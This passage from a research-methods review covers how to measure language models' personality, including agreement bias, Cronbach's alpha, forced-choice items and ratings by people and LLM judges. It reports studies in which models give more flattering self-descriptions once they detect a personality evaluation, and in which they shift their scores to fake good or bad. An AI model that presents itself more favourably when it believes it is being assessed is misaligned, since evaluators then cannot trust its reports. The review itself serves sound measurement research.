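The researchers could not separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or the way a model interpreted the translated statements. A difference in scores between languages could therefore reflect a fault in the questionnaire or a real difference in the model's behaviour. If a translator has made "I am sometimes careless" stronger in Mandarin, the Mandarin score is wrong. If the model really is more careful with Mandarin speakers, both scores are right and the profile needs a column for each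 language. Real changes in behaviour are possible, since Digital Trends mentions an Anthropic study of real conversations in which Claude also behaved differently across languages. Anthropic does not know whether those differences are a flaw or an adaptation to different cultural norms.

Keeping the language constant and changing something else can help narrow down the causes. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes research in which GPT-4o filled in another personality questionnaire in six languages and also answered as a native English speaker from each of five countries. The English-speaking personas could all read the same items, so translation cannot explain any differences among them. But asking the model to play a nationality brings in stereotypes, so this tests prompted personas. For a default profile, it would be better to have a second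 translator put the items back into the original language and to check a sample of the model's conversations in both languages.

### Agreement among the items: Cronbach's alpha

The most common reliability figure in questionnaire research needs no second round of testing. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items on a scale rise and fall together from one respondent to another. The researcher rescores the reverse-keyed items, calculates the correlation between every pair of items, and takes the average, r. With k items, alpha is

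α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of .20 have an alpha of 2 / 2.8 = .71. Sixty items with the same average correlation have an alpha of 12 / 12.8 = .94, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items are loosely related. For comparison, the five BFI-2 scales had alphas of .78 to .88 in *Personality profiles and coaching leadership preferences among Chinese female basketball players*.

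Alpha requires respondents who differ from one another. In a study of AI models, the respondents can be many models, each counted once, or one model under many prompts. If the prompts assign personas, the personas themselves create differences between respondents, so a high alpha may mainly show that the model plays each persona consistently from item to item.

A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, but not what it is. If some models agree with nearly everything and others disagree with nearly everything, the answers to ten statements about caution will correlate whether or not the models differ in caution.

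### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues make this problem measurable with a simple model of an answer:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the trait. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. (In the formula for alpha, k is instead the number of items.) The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards "agree" and negative for one who leans towards "disagree". The last term, ε (epsilon), is noise that differs from item to item.

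Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answer to the forward items, F, is then θ + b. The mean answer to the reverse items before rescoring, R, is 6 − θ + b. The trait pushes the two means in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction, so a subtraction isolates the trait and an addition isolates the bias:

θ = 3 + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose a model and a person both fill in a caution scale.

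| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | +1.0 |
| Person | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |

The person agrees with "I check before I act" and disagrees with "I act without checking". The model agrees with both, slightly more with the first. If the scale had only forward items, like the first statement, both would score 4.2 and look equally cautious. If it had only reverse items, like the second, the person would still score 4.2 after rescoring, but the model would score 2.2. A balanced scale averages the two results and gives the model 3.2.

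The same arithmetic shows how a bias can produce a high alpha. In a hypothetical group of models, the trait has a variance of 0.1, the bias has a variance of 0.9, and the noise on each item has a variance of 0.6. Two forward items share both the trait and the bias, so their correlation is (0.1 + 0.9) / 1.6 = .625. A forward item and a rescored reverse item also share the trait, but the bias raises one score and lowers the other, so their correlation is (0.1 − 0.9) / 1.6 = −.5.

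Ten forward items therefore have an alpha of .94. For the same models, a scale with five forward and five reversed items has an alpha of 0, because the positive and negative correlations cancel exactly. If the two variances are swapped, so that the models differ mostly in the trait, alpha is .94 for the forward scale and .93 for the balanced one.

### What 56 models and 20,993 people answered

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item Big Five questionnaire to their 56 models in its original human wording, at temperature 0, and compared the answers with archived answers from 20,993 people. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. For each trait, they correlated respondents' mean answers to the forward-keyed items with their mean answers to the reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly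 in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items then agree less with the reverse-keyed ones, and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

The correlations ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism in people, but from +.61 for agreeableness to +.81 for extraversion in models. With the five models that gave every item the same number excluded, the models' correlations still ranged from +.55 to +.74.

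The correlation, ρ (rho), also gives how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias. With many items on each side, noise is negligible and the share is (1 + ρ) / 2. For extraversion in models, this is (1 + .81) / 2, or about 90%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% between people.

The researchers then added 24 measures of risk preference, some of them questionnaires and some behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. In a task, an item counts as reverse-keyed if the risky choice is in the other position, for example "A" instead of "B". This made 29 instruments, ranging from scales with no reverse-keyed items to fully balanced ones. (One questionnaire can contain several.)

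Among models, the share of reverse-keyed items in an instrument predicted the average correlation between its items almost perfectly (r = −.95). On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, that average was .61 and alpha was between .85 and .96, which most researchers would accept as good reliability. On balanced instruments, the average fell to about zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. With ten items, an average correlation of −.035 is enough to produce an alpha of about −.5. In people, the relation was much weaker (r = −.41), and balanced instruments still had clearly positive internal consistency.

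Several checks support the result. It held in all ten combinations of fresh or continuous conversation, two ways of extracting answers, and normal or reversed answer options. It was about as strong in models above the median size of 7.5 billion parameters as in those below it. Mishandled negation, a common problem in models, does not explain it either. When the researchers kept only the reverse-keyed personality items without a negation, the correlations between forward and reverse means hardly changed.

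Comparing a questionnaire with a version that reverses the answer scale for every item can expose a model that prefers high numbers. Neither version is fit to use on its own, though, because the reversal changes the direction of the bias on every item at once. Answers to forward and reverse items still move together, so alpha is as misleading as before. Meyer and colleagues propose reversing the scale for half the items, which might balance a questionnaire with little effort, but they have not tested it.

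### Profiles that change with the choice of items

A model's published profile can shift considerably with the choice of items alone. Meyer and colleagues calculated each profile twice, once from forward items and once from reverse items, on the 14 instruments that had both. The average person's two profiles nearly matched, with a mean absolute bias of 0.09. The models' biases ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, and even leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had two noticeably different profiles. The gap was larger for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), which the researchers think may be because training data contains more material about personality tests, including the usual patterns of answers.

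A developer could benefit from this without cheating. If a model tends to agree, a questionnaire made mostly of statements like "I am careful" will make it look careful, and many borrowed questionnaires are of that kind. Meyer and colleagues therefore call for re-evaluating the profiles and reliability figures that others have published, and give a framework developed at Cambridge as an example. *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, reports that the framework's developers used the same set of contextual prompts with both the BFI and a 300-question inventory. Those prompts may themselves have created differences between answers, so a re-evaluation would have to account for them as well as for the keying.

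Some models leaned towards "agree" and others towards "disagree", so the bias is not simply the tendency of assistants to agree with their users. Each model's lean was fairly stable, particularly within one questionnaire. Meyer and colleagues do not settle what causes the bias.

### How far the conclusion reaches

They call the profiles of LLMs "largely a measurement artifact" in their title. The evidence for this is strong for the models they tested as a group. It is less certain for any particular commercial model, because 46 of the 56 models were open-source, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Small models may not understand what an item is about, and a model that ignores the content will answer forward and reverse items alike. Among the open-source models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the correlations of −.14 to −.25 were not significant. But with 46 models, a correlation has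 to reach about .29 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of size.

The ten proprietary models, tested in April and May 2026, were less biased than the open-source ones, with a mean absolute bias of 0.23 compared with 0.48. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare them with the average of all the people, which makes the proprietary models look consistently worse. The median person is the fairer standard because averaging thousands of people cancels out their opposing tendencies to agree or disagree, and nobody did the same for each model.

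The 81% to 90% is bias's share of the differences between models, so it does not by itself measure how large the bias is. Suppose people's positions on a trait have a variance of 0.36 and their biases a variance of 0.04. Bias then accounts for 10% of the total. Now suppose a group of models has the same variance in bias but a variance of only 0.005 in the trait, because their developers all trained them towards the same helpful manner. Bias then accounts for 0.04 / 0.045, or 89%, although the models are no more biased than the people.

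Both causes probably contribute. The open-source models have larger biases than people, but they also differed little in the trait. Meyer and colleagues' estimates for the models cluster near the midpoint of the scale, while those for people are spread along it. A score may describe each of ten models correctly and still fail to separate them, so the cause matters little for ranking models but a great deal for judging whether one model is agreeable.

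A balanced questionnaire can partly show whether a single model tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. The BFI-2 has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so a model that agreed with everything would score near 3. ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 for open-mindedness in English. Its forward mean cannot be above 5, so its rescored reverse mean must be at least 4.48. The agreement bias is half the difference between the two means, and therefore at most 0.26. The chatbot must have agreed with the forward-keyed items and disagreed with the reverse-keyed ones.

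The response model cannot distinguish an AI model that answers 3 to every item from a respondent who considered each item and came out in the middle. The formulas give both a trait of 3 and a bias of 0. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out preferences for the midpoint or the ends of the scale. A researcher can catch the constant 3 by first checking how much a model's answers vary from item to item.

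Some of the apparent bias may also be a real pattern of choices. In one of the risk tasks, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains but takes it with losses would therefore look the same on that task as a model that favours one position. The personality questionnaire does not have this problem, so it provides stronger evidence of bias.

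Reporting F and R for every scale, alongside alpha and the results of the rewording check, would let readers calculate the trait and the bias and see whether a model had agreed with everything. Readers still couldn't tell whether it had picked the flattering answer to each item, because socially desirable responding raises the answer to "I am careful" and lowers the answer to "I am careless", just as real carefulness would.

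## Controlling for a model's general tendency to call itself good

Balanced keying cancels a response bias but not self-praise, because self-praise depends on the meaning of each item, as a real trait does. In the response model from the previous section, let v be the number of points that self-praise adds to a model's rating of a desirable trait. The mean answer to the forward items is then θ + v + b, and the mean answer to the reverse items is 6 − θ − v + b. The formula for the trait, 3 + (F − R) / 2, now gives θ + v instead of θ. If a model's true carefulness is 3.2 and self-praise adds one point, its forward mean is 4.2 and its reverse mean is 1.8, the same as for the careful person in the earlier example, and its bias comes out as 0. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their own results count flattering answers as part of the trait, since people admire agreeableness and dislike neuroticism.

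Socially desirable responding means choosing the answer that looks good instead of the accurate one. Self-assessed virtue is a model's general tendency to describe itself as good. Researchers estimate it across many desirable traits. High self-assessed virtue may reflect either exaggeration or an accurate self-description.

### Why separate virtues can look like one trait

In a hypothetical group of models, true honesty, kindness and diligence are unrelated, and each has a variance of 0.1. If self-praise has a variance of 0.3 and affects all three self-ratings equally, each rating has a variance of 0.4, and any two ratings have a correlation of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A researcher who saw only the ratings would conclude that the three virtues were nearly one trait.

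The same correlation could arise without flattery if developers who train hard for honesty also train hard for kindness and diligence. In Zierahn and colleagues' study, four of the Big Five traits merged, with correlations of .92 or higher, which fits either explanation.

People also tend to rate themselves higher on socially desirable personality items. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) found a moderate to strong linear relation between an item's average rating and its social desirability. One way they measured desirability was with the first principal component, the weighted sum of items that captures as much of the variation in answers as possible. They suggest that a high average rating can help researchers spot items that invite flattering answers.

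### How answers change when a model sees more items

The study mentioned earlier, in which models recognised Big Five surveys after a handful of questions, was also an early demonstration of socially desirable responding in LLMs. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of 1 to 20 items, with a new conversation for each batch so that a model never saw the items in other batches. If answers depended only on the item, batch size would make no difference.

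It made a large difference to GPT-4's scores. The table gives the average scores on the five-point scale and each change in standard deviations of human scores.

| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 up |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 up |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 up |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 up |
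| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 down |

All the models gave more flattering answers as the number of items rose from one to ten. The average shift was 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. The effect persisted with paraphrased items, random orders and different temperatures.

Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that someone was assessing their personality. After five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5, whose answers shifted less, did so 45% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers became more flattering even when it saw only one item. Since it had no earlier answers in that case, this is good evidence that the model wasn't merely matching them.

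Agreement bias explains only part of the shift. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points on average when every item was worded positively and by 0.37 when every item was reverse-coded. If agreement bias adds as much to one figure as it takes from the other, their average of about 0.57 points is the shift due to the meaning of the items. This is a rough estimate, since the reversed items contained negations and may also differ from the others in ways besides direction.

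Either set of scores could be inaccurate. GPT-4's one-item scores were mostly close to 3, which may reflect noncommittal answers to an odd question rather than candid answers. The experiment shows that context changes how flattering a self-description is, but it doesn't show how much of the 4.20 for conscientiousness is inflation.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, reports a similar shift on depression and anxiety questionnaires, where average scores fell by up to 1.3 standard deviations when models detected an evaluation. Smaller models distorted their answers more on these questionnaires and larger reasoning models more on lifestyle questionnaires, so the tendency does not simply grow with size, as Salecha and colleagues' results had suggested. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the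 field, describes models that avoided claiming less admired values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them when prompted indirectly.

### Consistent virtue scores

Flattering answers can be very consistent with each other. In Salecha and colleagues' study, Cronbach's alpha was above .8 for each trait. But consistent answers are not necessarily accurate, even on a test of virtue that does not ask the model to describe itself.

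*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) tested models from nine families with VirtueMap, an instrument based on Aristotle's ethics. The models were given seven everyday dilemmas, each with five possible responses, and ranked the responses from most to least ethically preferable. In one dilemma, a colleague has made a mistake in a report that management has already praised, and the responses range from reporting the mistake immediately to leaving the report unchanged.

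To score the rankings, the researchers ordered the five responses by how strongly each expressed a given virtue. More than 100 people checked each ordering, and the researchers kept it only if at least 95% confirmed it. A model whose ranking matches the ordering for truthfulness scores 100 for truthfulness on that dilemma, and one with the reverse ranking scores 0. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a perfect ranking lowers the score by 5 points.

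Over 44 complete runs, the models' mean rank consistency was 90.3%. When a model ranked the responses to the same dilemma twice, it put about nine out of ten pairs in the same order, while random rankings would agree on five out of ten. Average scores ranged from 76.9 for temperance to 90.4 for practical wisdom. Claude had the highest score for truthfulness, 86.0.

That 86.0 means that Claude tended to rank truthful responses as ethically preferable. A model could rank them that way every time and still hide its own mistakes in a spreadsheet, because the prompt calls only for a moral judgement and gives the model nothing to report or conceal. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos describe the profiles as response patterns under a specific protocol, not as evidence that LLMs possess virtues. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports fairly stable profiles and a socially desirable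 style, but similarly leaves the comparison with behaviour outside the test to other research.

### Measuring the distortion and limiting it

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how much a model can improve its scores by trying to look good, and then built a questionnaire that makes this harder. They needed respondents whose correct scores they knew, so they created 50 personas with set levels of the Big Five traits. Each persona's description gave the level of all five traits, using words such as "extremely" or "a bit".

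Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as each persona. One instruction told the persona to be as honest as possible, and the other told it to give a really good impression. Each model did this in two formats, for a total of 1,800 completed questionnaires in the full design.

The researchers estimated trait scores with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that use the whole pattern of answers and let some items reflect a trait more strongly than others. They calculated each persona's shift by subtracting its score under the honest instruction from its score under the look-good instruction. They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive shift always meant a better impression. The effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.

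This effect size depends on how large and how uniform the shifts are. If the personas' scores rise by 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effect size is 2, but if they rise by 1 with a standard deviation of 1, it is only 1. The effect size is therefore not comparable with Salecha and colleagues' figures, which express the shift in human standard deviations.

For the new format, the researchers had to know how desirable each statement was. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the statements thirty times, on a scale from 1 to 9, for how desirable the characteristic is in an adult. The two models' average ratings correlated at .99. Both models also rated 100 adjectives that humans had already rated, and their ratings correlated at .95 with the human ones. Models seem less accurate about how far people exaggerate. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models'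 Representations* (Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn, 2026) reports that LLMs reproduced people's self-enhancement but overestimated its size. Researchers can thus reasonably use models to rate how desirable statements sound, but should not rely on them to estimate how many points to subtract from a score to correct for exaggeration.

From 98 statements, an optimisation program chose 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair had to come from different traits, and the program made the largest difference in desirability within any pair as small as possible. It also used each trait 12 times and each combination of two traits three times. The largest difference was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. Three of the pairs were:

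| Statement | Desirability | Partner | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others. | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure. | 9.00 |
| Don't talk a lot. | 4.98 | Believe that too much tax money goes to support artists. | 4.90 |
| Cut others to pieces. | 1.00 | Dislike myself. | 1.02 |

In the graded forced-choice format, the model uses a seven-point scale to rate which of two statements describes it better and by how much. In the other format, it rates the same 60 statements one by one. A model that tends to describe itself favorably can claim both to respect others and to remain calm when it rates the statements separately, but neither answer makes it look better when it has to compare them.

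Counting how often each respondent chose each trait would give every respondent the same total across traits, so nobody could score high on everything. Okada and colleagues instead used an item response theory (IRT) model in which each statement has a strength that depends on the respondent's trait score, and the choice between two statements depends on the difference between their strengths.

The instruction to look good produced a significant shift toward desirability in all 45 combinations of nine models and five traits with separate ratings, but in only 4 with matched pairs. Some models still shifted noticeably with matched pairs, and larger models were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones. The matched-pair format collects 30 answers instead of 60. If each answer were equally informative, the extra noise alone would shrink the effect size by about 30%, which is too little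 to explain a fall from large effects to mostly negligible ones.

However, under the honest instruction, separate ratings often recovered the personas' known profiles better than matched pairs did. Most of the correlations between known and estimated scores were at least .50 with matched pairs, and Okada and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally limited. But at .50, the estimates share only a quarter of their variance with the known scores, even though the prompt had spelled out the personas' traits. Part of the loss may arise because matched pairs produce half as many answers. The researchers recommend separate ratings for checking a prompted persona under honest conditions and matched pairs for audits in which a model may try to look good.

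The way the statements are paired probably also contributes to the loss. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the admired end of their traits or both describe the opposite end. If a respondent became better on all five traits by the same amount, it would find both statements in a pair more accurate, or both less accurate, and its answers would stay nearly the same. The format is therefore good at showing whether a model is more agreeable than conscientious, but it reveals much less about whether one model is better overall than another, whether or not the difference is real.

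### What each control can remove

Comparing a model's scores under instructions to answer honestly and instructions to look good measures how easily the questionnaire can be gamed and how well the model follows instructions, but not how much the model inflates its scores by default. If one model's score rises from 3.5 to 5 and another's from 4.8 to 5, the second may have shifted less because its score was already inflated. Also asking for a bad impression shows how far scores can move in both directions. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) tested both with seven models in simulated job selection and forensic evaluation. Most models scored lower on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism when the scenario rewarded looking good and higher when it rewarded looking bad, by amounts that differed between traits and models.

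Telling a model to be honest also doesn't guarantee an honest baseline. *GenPT* (2026) compared a neutral prompt with one about a job interview and one about a confidential counselling room, where the model was told to answer honestly. On a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, answers shifted in the healthy direction in the job interview, and did so even more consistently in the counselling room, although people tend to disclose more distress there.

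Forced choice controls for this tendency only if the paired options sound equally good. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), Yazan had four models choose which of two qualities a future update should improve, for all 496 pairs of 32 qualities. Honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons and pride 9.7%. Yazan did not control for how good each quality sounds, so the ranking may largely reflect which qualities people praise. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, swapping the order of the options also changed the winner in nearly half of the pairs with a clear winner, so researchers should present each pair in both orders.

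Another approach is to separate description from praise by using words that describe the same behaviour kindly and unkindly.

| | Flattering word | Unflattering word |
|---|---|---|
| Takes few risks | careful | timid |
| Takes many risks | bold | reckless |

Suppose a model rates itself 5 for careful, 3 for timid, 4 for bold and 1 for reckless. The cautious words (careful and timid) average 4 and the risky ones (bold and reckless) average 2.5, so the model favours cautious words by 1.5 points. The flattering words (careful and bold) average 4.5 and the unflattering ones (timid and reckless) average 2, so it favours flattering words by 2.5 points. With only "careful" and "reckless", the 4-point difference would have combined caution with self-flattery.

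This works for caution because people can admire or criticise it. It is much harder for honesty, because "tactless" is an unflattering word for someone who tells the truth, but a tactful model can be just as honest. A researcher can still make the wording more neutral. Bäckström and Björklund had undergraduates rewrite personality items to sound less good or bad. The new items were less desirable and largely kept the five traits and their reliability, though they call the method "no miracle cure". For a model, "I give honest answers" might become "When a user shares a plan, I mention its flaws even if the user has not asked about them." The new item sounds less like a virtue, but it covers only a small part of honesty.

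Researchers can also keep the items unchanged and estimate self-praise statistically. They fit a model in which each answer depends partly on the trait being measured and partly on a general evaluative factor that all desirable items share. Removing this factor leaves the trait-specific part of the score. If several traits correlate .92 with one another, as in Zierahn and colleagues' study, only about 8% of each trait's reliable variance is left. Twenty-five models are also far too few to estimate a separate weight for each of dozens of items, so a plain average over many desirable traits is a safer estimate of self-assessed virtue.

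That average should exclude the trait under study. If honesty is one of ten uncorrelated traits with equal variances, it correlates .32 with the average of all ten merely because the average includes honesty.

### A worked partial correlation

A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores would be related among models with the same value on a third. Here the two scores are a model's self-rated honesty (S) and its honesty as rated by others (O), and the third is its self-assessed virtue (V):

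partial correlation = (r_SO − r_SV × r_OV) / √((1 − r_SV²) × (1 − r_OV²))

In a hypothetical study, self-rated and outside-rated honesty correlate .30. Self-assessed virtue correlates .80 with self-rated honesty and .35 with outside-rated honesty. The partial correlation between the two honesty ratings, controlling for self-assessed virtue, has a numerator of .30 − .80 × .35 = .02 and a denominator of √(.36 × .8775) = .56, which gives about .04. Among models that call themselves equally good, those that rate themselves as more honest are therefore rated hardly any more honest by others.

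Now change only one figure, the correlation between outside-rated honesty and self-assessed virtue.

| Outside-rated honesty and self-assessed virtue | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| .35 | .04 |
| .20 | .24 |
| 0 | .50 |

When this figure is 0, self-assessed virtue doesn't predict how honest others consider the model. It only adds irrelevant variation to the self-ratings, and removing that variation raises the correlation from .30 to .50. The same correction can therefore eliminate a correlation or strengthen it.

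Despite the .04, the self-ratings could be of some use to a buyer who wants the more honest of two models, because their original correlation with outside ratings is still .30. But in this example they predict honesty almost entirely because they reflect how favorably a model rates itself in general, so they would be a poor guide to a model that is kind and diligent but not honest.

### Substance or style

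The psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa raised the main objection to such corrections in their work on people. Someone who claims many virtues may really have them. If so, a social desirability score partly reflects real virtue, and subtracting it removes that virtue from the measurement along with the exaggeration. A kind and conscientious person would then lose more points than an unkind and careless one who admitted these faults.

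The objection applies to models too, because developers deliberately train them to be honest, kind and careful. If some developers succeed better than others, their models should rate themselves higher, and those ratings would be accurate. Correcting for self-assessed virtue would then hide a real difference that buyers want to see. Matched pairs carry the same risk, because they reveal little about differences that span all the traits.

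To decide whether to correct for self-assessed virtue, researchers can test whether it agrees with outside ratings. They average each model's self-ratings over many desirable traits, average the outside ratings over the same traits, and correlate the two averages across models. If the correlation is close to zero, self-assessed virtue is mostly response style, and removing it is justified. If the correlation is high, it contains real information, and researchers should report the uncorrected scores as well as the corrected ones.

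The outside raters must judge the model's behavior without seeing its self-description, or they may repeat its claims. Agreement could also come from a halo effect, in which a rater's good overall impression of the model raises every rating, so a high correlation is convincing only if the ratings themselves are sound.

The test also needs more models than most studies have. With 25 models, a correlation of .35 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.05 to .65, which includes both zero and a strong relationship. A study would need about 60 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .35 at the 5% significance level. It may need even more, because models from the same family are probably not fully independent.

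### When every model scores near the ceiling

All these statistical controls depend on differences between models. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged 4.58, 4.68 and 4.69 for openness on a five-point scale. The human average was 3.98, with a standard deviation of 0.66. The models' scores span only 0.11 points, and much of that could be noise.

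A ceiling can hide real differences. If three models would deserve a 5, a 6 and a 7 on a longer scale, all three get a 5 on a scale that ends at 5, and no later calculation can recover the differences from those scores. When all the scores are identical, their standard deviation is zero. A correlation divides by that standard deviation, so it is undefined, as is any partial correlation built on it.

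Less extreme cases are harder to notice. Suppose self-ratings and outside ratings correlate .50 in a varied group of models. If another group's self-ratings are spread only a quarter as widely and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation falls to about .14. A researcher would need nearly 190 models for a correlation of that size to reach significance, and with 25 would probably conclude that self-ratings are unrelated to honesty.

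The remedy is to change the questions. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, first tested altruism with scenarios that offered a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time. After he removed it, the share of generous choices ranged from 47.9% to 85.4% across 24 models. In a separate test that involved sorting words into self-interest and other-interest, 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1. Andric notes that this probably weakened the test's correlations with the other measures.

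A questionnaire on honesty could replace "I give honest answers" with items on which even well-trained models might differ, such as whether the model would point out its own mistake when the user is already satisfied with the work. If all the models still score near the top, the researcher can report that they all describe themselves as honest, but cannot use the scores to rank them.

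## Collecting ratings from people and from other models

A model can raise its self-report scores by describing itself well, but it can change a third-party rating only through what it writes or does. The rater may be a person, an LLM judge or an observer agent. Some researchers, including Contreras, combine people with LLM judges. The table separates ratings by people who read a model's outputs from ratings by people who talk to the model themselves.

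| Rater | What the rater sees | Cost | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reading outputs | Finished answers or transcripts | Pay and reading time | Missing factual errors, judging every trait by a general impression |
| Person talking to the model | Replies to that person's own requests | One conversation per person and model | Mixing up the model's character with the luck of one conversation |
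| LLM judge | Finished outputs, with written criteria | Very little per rating | Scoring too harshly or too generously, favouring its own or related outputs |
| Observer agent | A conversation that it helps to steer | Many generated messages before each rating | The same as an LLM judge, and influencing the behaviour it rates |

Huang and Hadfi paid people £2.25 each to read five dialogues and rate one of the speakers on 50 statements, which took about 15 minutes. Fifteen observer agents, with five conversations each, cost about $2.90, or roughly 20 cents per observer. At these prices, researchers can afford far more ratings from models than from people, but they still need people to check the models' ratings.

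People who read the same transcript see the same behaviour, so any disagreement in their ratings comes from the readers. If they each talk to the model instead, they get different replies, and their disagreement also reflects differences between the conversations. But only the people who talked to the model know what they wanted from it and whether they got it.

An LLM judge can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other on coarse questions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) asked people and GPT-4.1-mini which end of a trait scale, such as joyful or miserable, each of 100 short texts expressed. Pairs of people agreed on 76% of the texts, and the judge agreed with people on 73%. The researchers used the judge only for such coarse decisions because they consider its finer numerical scores unreliable. A small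 difference in a judge's average rating, such as 3.8 versus 4.0, therefore needs support from other raters.

Judges also differ greatly in how generous they are. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models score creative work from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' work an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave it 6.02. If each judge rated a different model, one model could score 2.5 points higher only because its judge was more generous. Every rater should therefore rate every model, or at least a balanced share of them. Researchers should also check that each judge uses enough of the scale. On every criterion, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, which leaves little room to tell good work from bad.

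### Sampling the behaviour

A good prompt gives a model the chance to show a trait without asking for it. To rate honesty, a researcher could write a prompt in which a user shares a business plan with an obvious mistake in the costs and asks for help with the spelling. Some models will mention the mistake and others will correct only the spelling. If the user instead asks whether anything is wrong with the plan, nearly every model will point out the mistake, so the raters will learn little about how the models differ.

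Models can write such prompts if the instructions are strict. Huang and Hadfi told GPT-4o to describe concrete everyday situations without assuming anything about the subject's personality or how it would react. Geng and colleagues had a judge reject scenarios that named the trait, did not distinguish between its two ends, or would lead almost anyone to the same response.

Collecting several answers per prompt shows how much a model varies when the situation stays the same, but adding prompts usually makes the average more precise than adding answers does. Suppose the variance of a model's scores is 0.3 between prompts and 0.3 between answers to the same prompt. With 12 prompts and ten answers to each, the standard error of the average is √(0.3 / 12 + 0.3 / 120) = 0.17. With 40 prompts and three answers to each, the raters still read 120 answers, but the standard error falls to 0.10.

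Raters should not know which model they are rating, because they may already have opinions about it. The researcher removes model and company names from the text, including places where a model introduces itself, and shuffles the outputs so raters do not see one model's answers all together.

All raters should use the same scale and statements as the self-report, with only "I" changed to "the model". Otherwise, a low correlation between self-ratings and outside ratings might only mean that the questionnaires measured different things. Raters also need a "cannot tell" option, because a transcript about holiday plans, for example, may contain no evidence about whether the model admits mistakes, and a forced answer would then be a guess.

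### A questionnaire for users

Researchers who want people to rate a chatbot have mostly borrowed questionnaires written for humans or lists of adjectives. *The Artificial Personality Model* introduces an alternative, the Artificial Personality Questionnaire (APQ). Users fill it in after interacting with a system, and most of its statements describe behaviour, such as "The system hardly varies its tone."

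The researchers drafted 127 statements and cut them to 90 after four experts reviewed them. They then tested the questionnaire on 395 people in three experiments. In the first, 172 people asked for film recommendations from versions of GPT-4o with different kinds of humour. In the second, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot handling a parcel return. In the third, 135 people asked GPT-4o-mini whether emails were phishing attempts.

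The research version has 69 items and seven factors, which are groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. The factors are agreeableness, humour, artificiality, Machiavellianism, service orientation, conscientiousness and honesty. Machiavellianism covers manipulation, control and intrusiveness. A core version has 41 items and leaves out conscientiousness, which appeared as a factor only in the first experiment, and honesty, which appeared only in the third. The second experiment produced no stable factors, perhaps because it had too few participants.

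Users did notice differences that the researchers had created. Their average rating for aggressive humour was 4.00 for the version given that kind of humour and no more than 2.29 for any other version. In the third experiment, the APQ's six scales had alphas of .74 to .93, compared with .25 to .53 for the five scales of a short Big Five questionnaire. This comparison favours the APQ because the researchers had used the same ratings to decide which of its items belonged together, so a test with new participants would be fairer.

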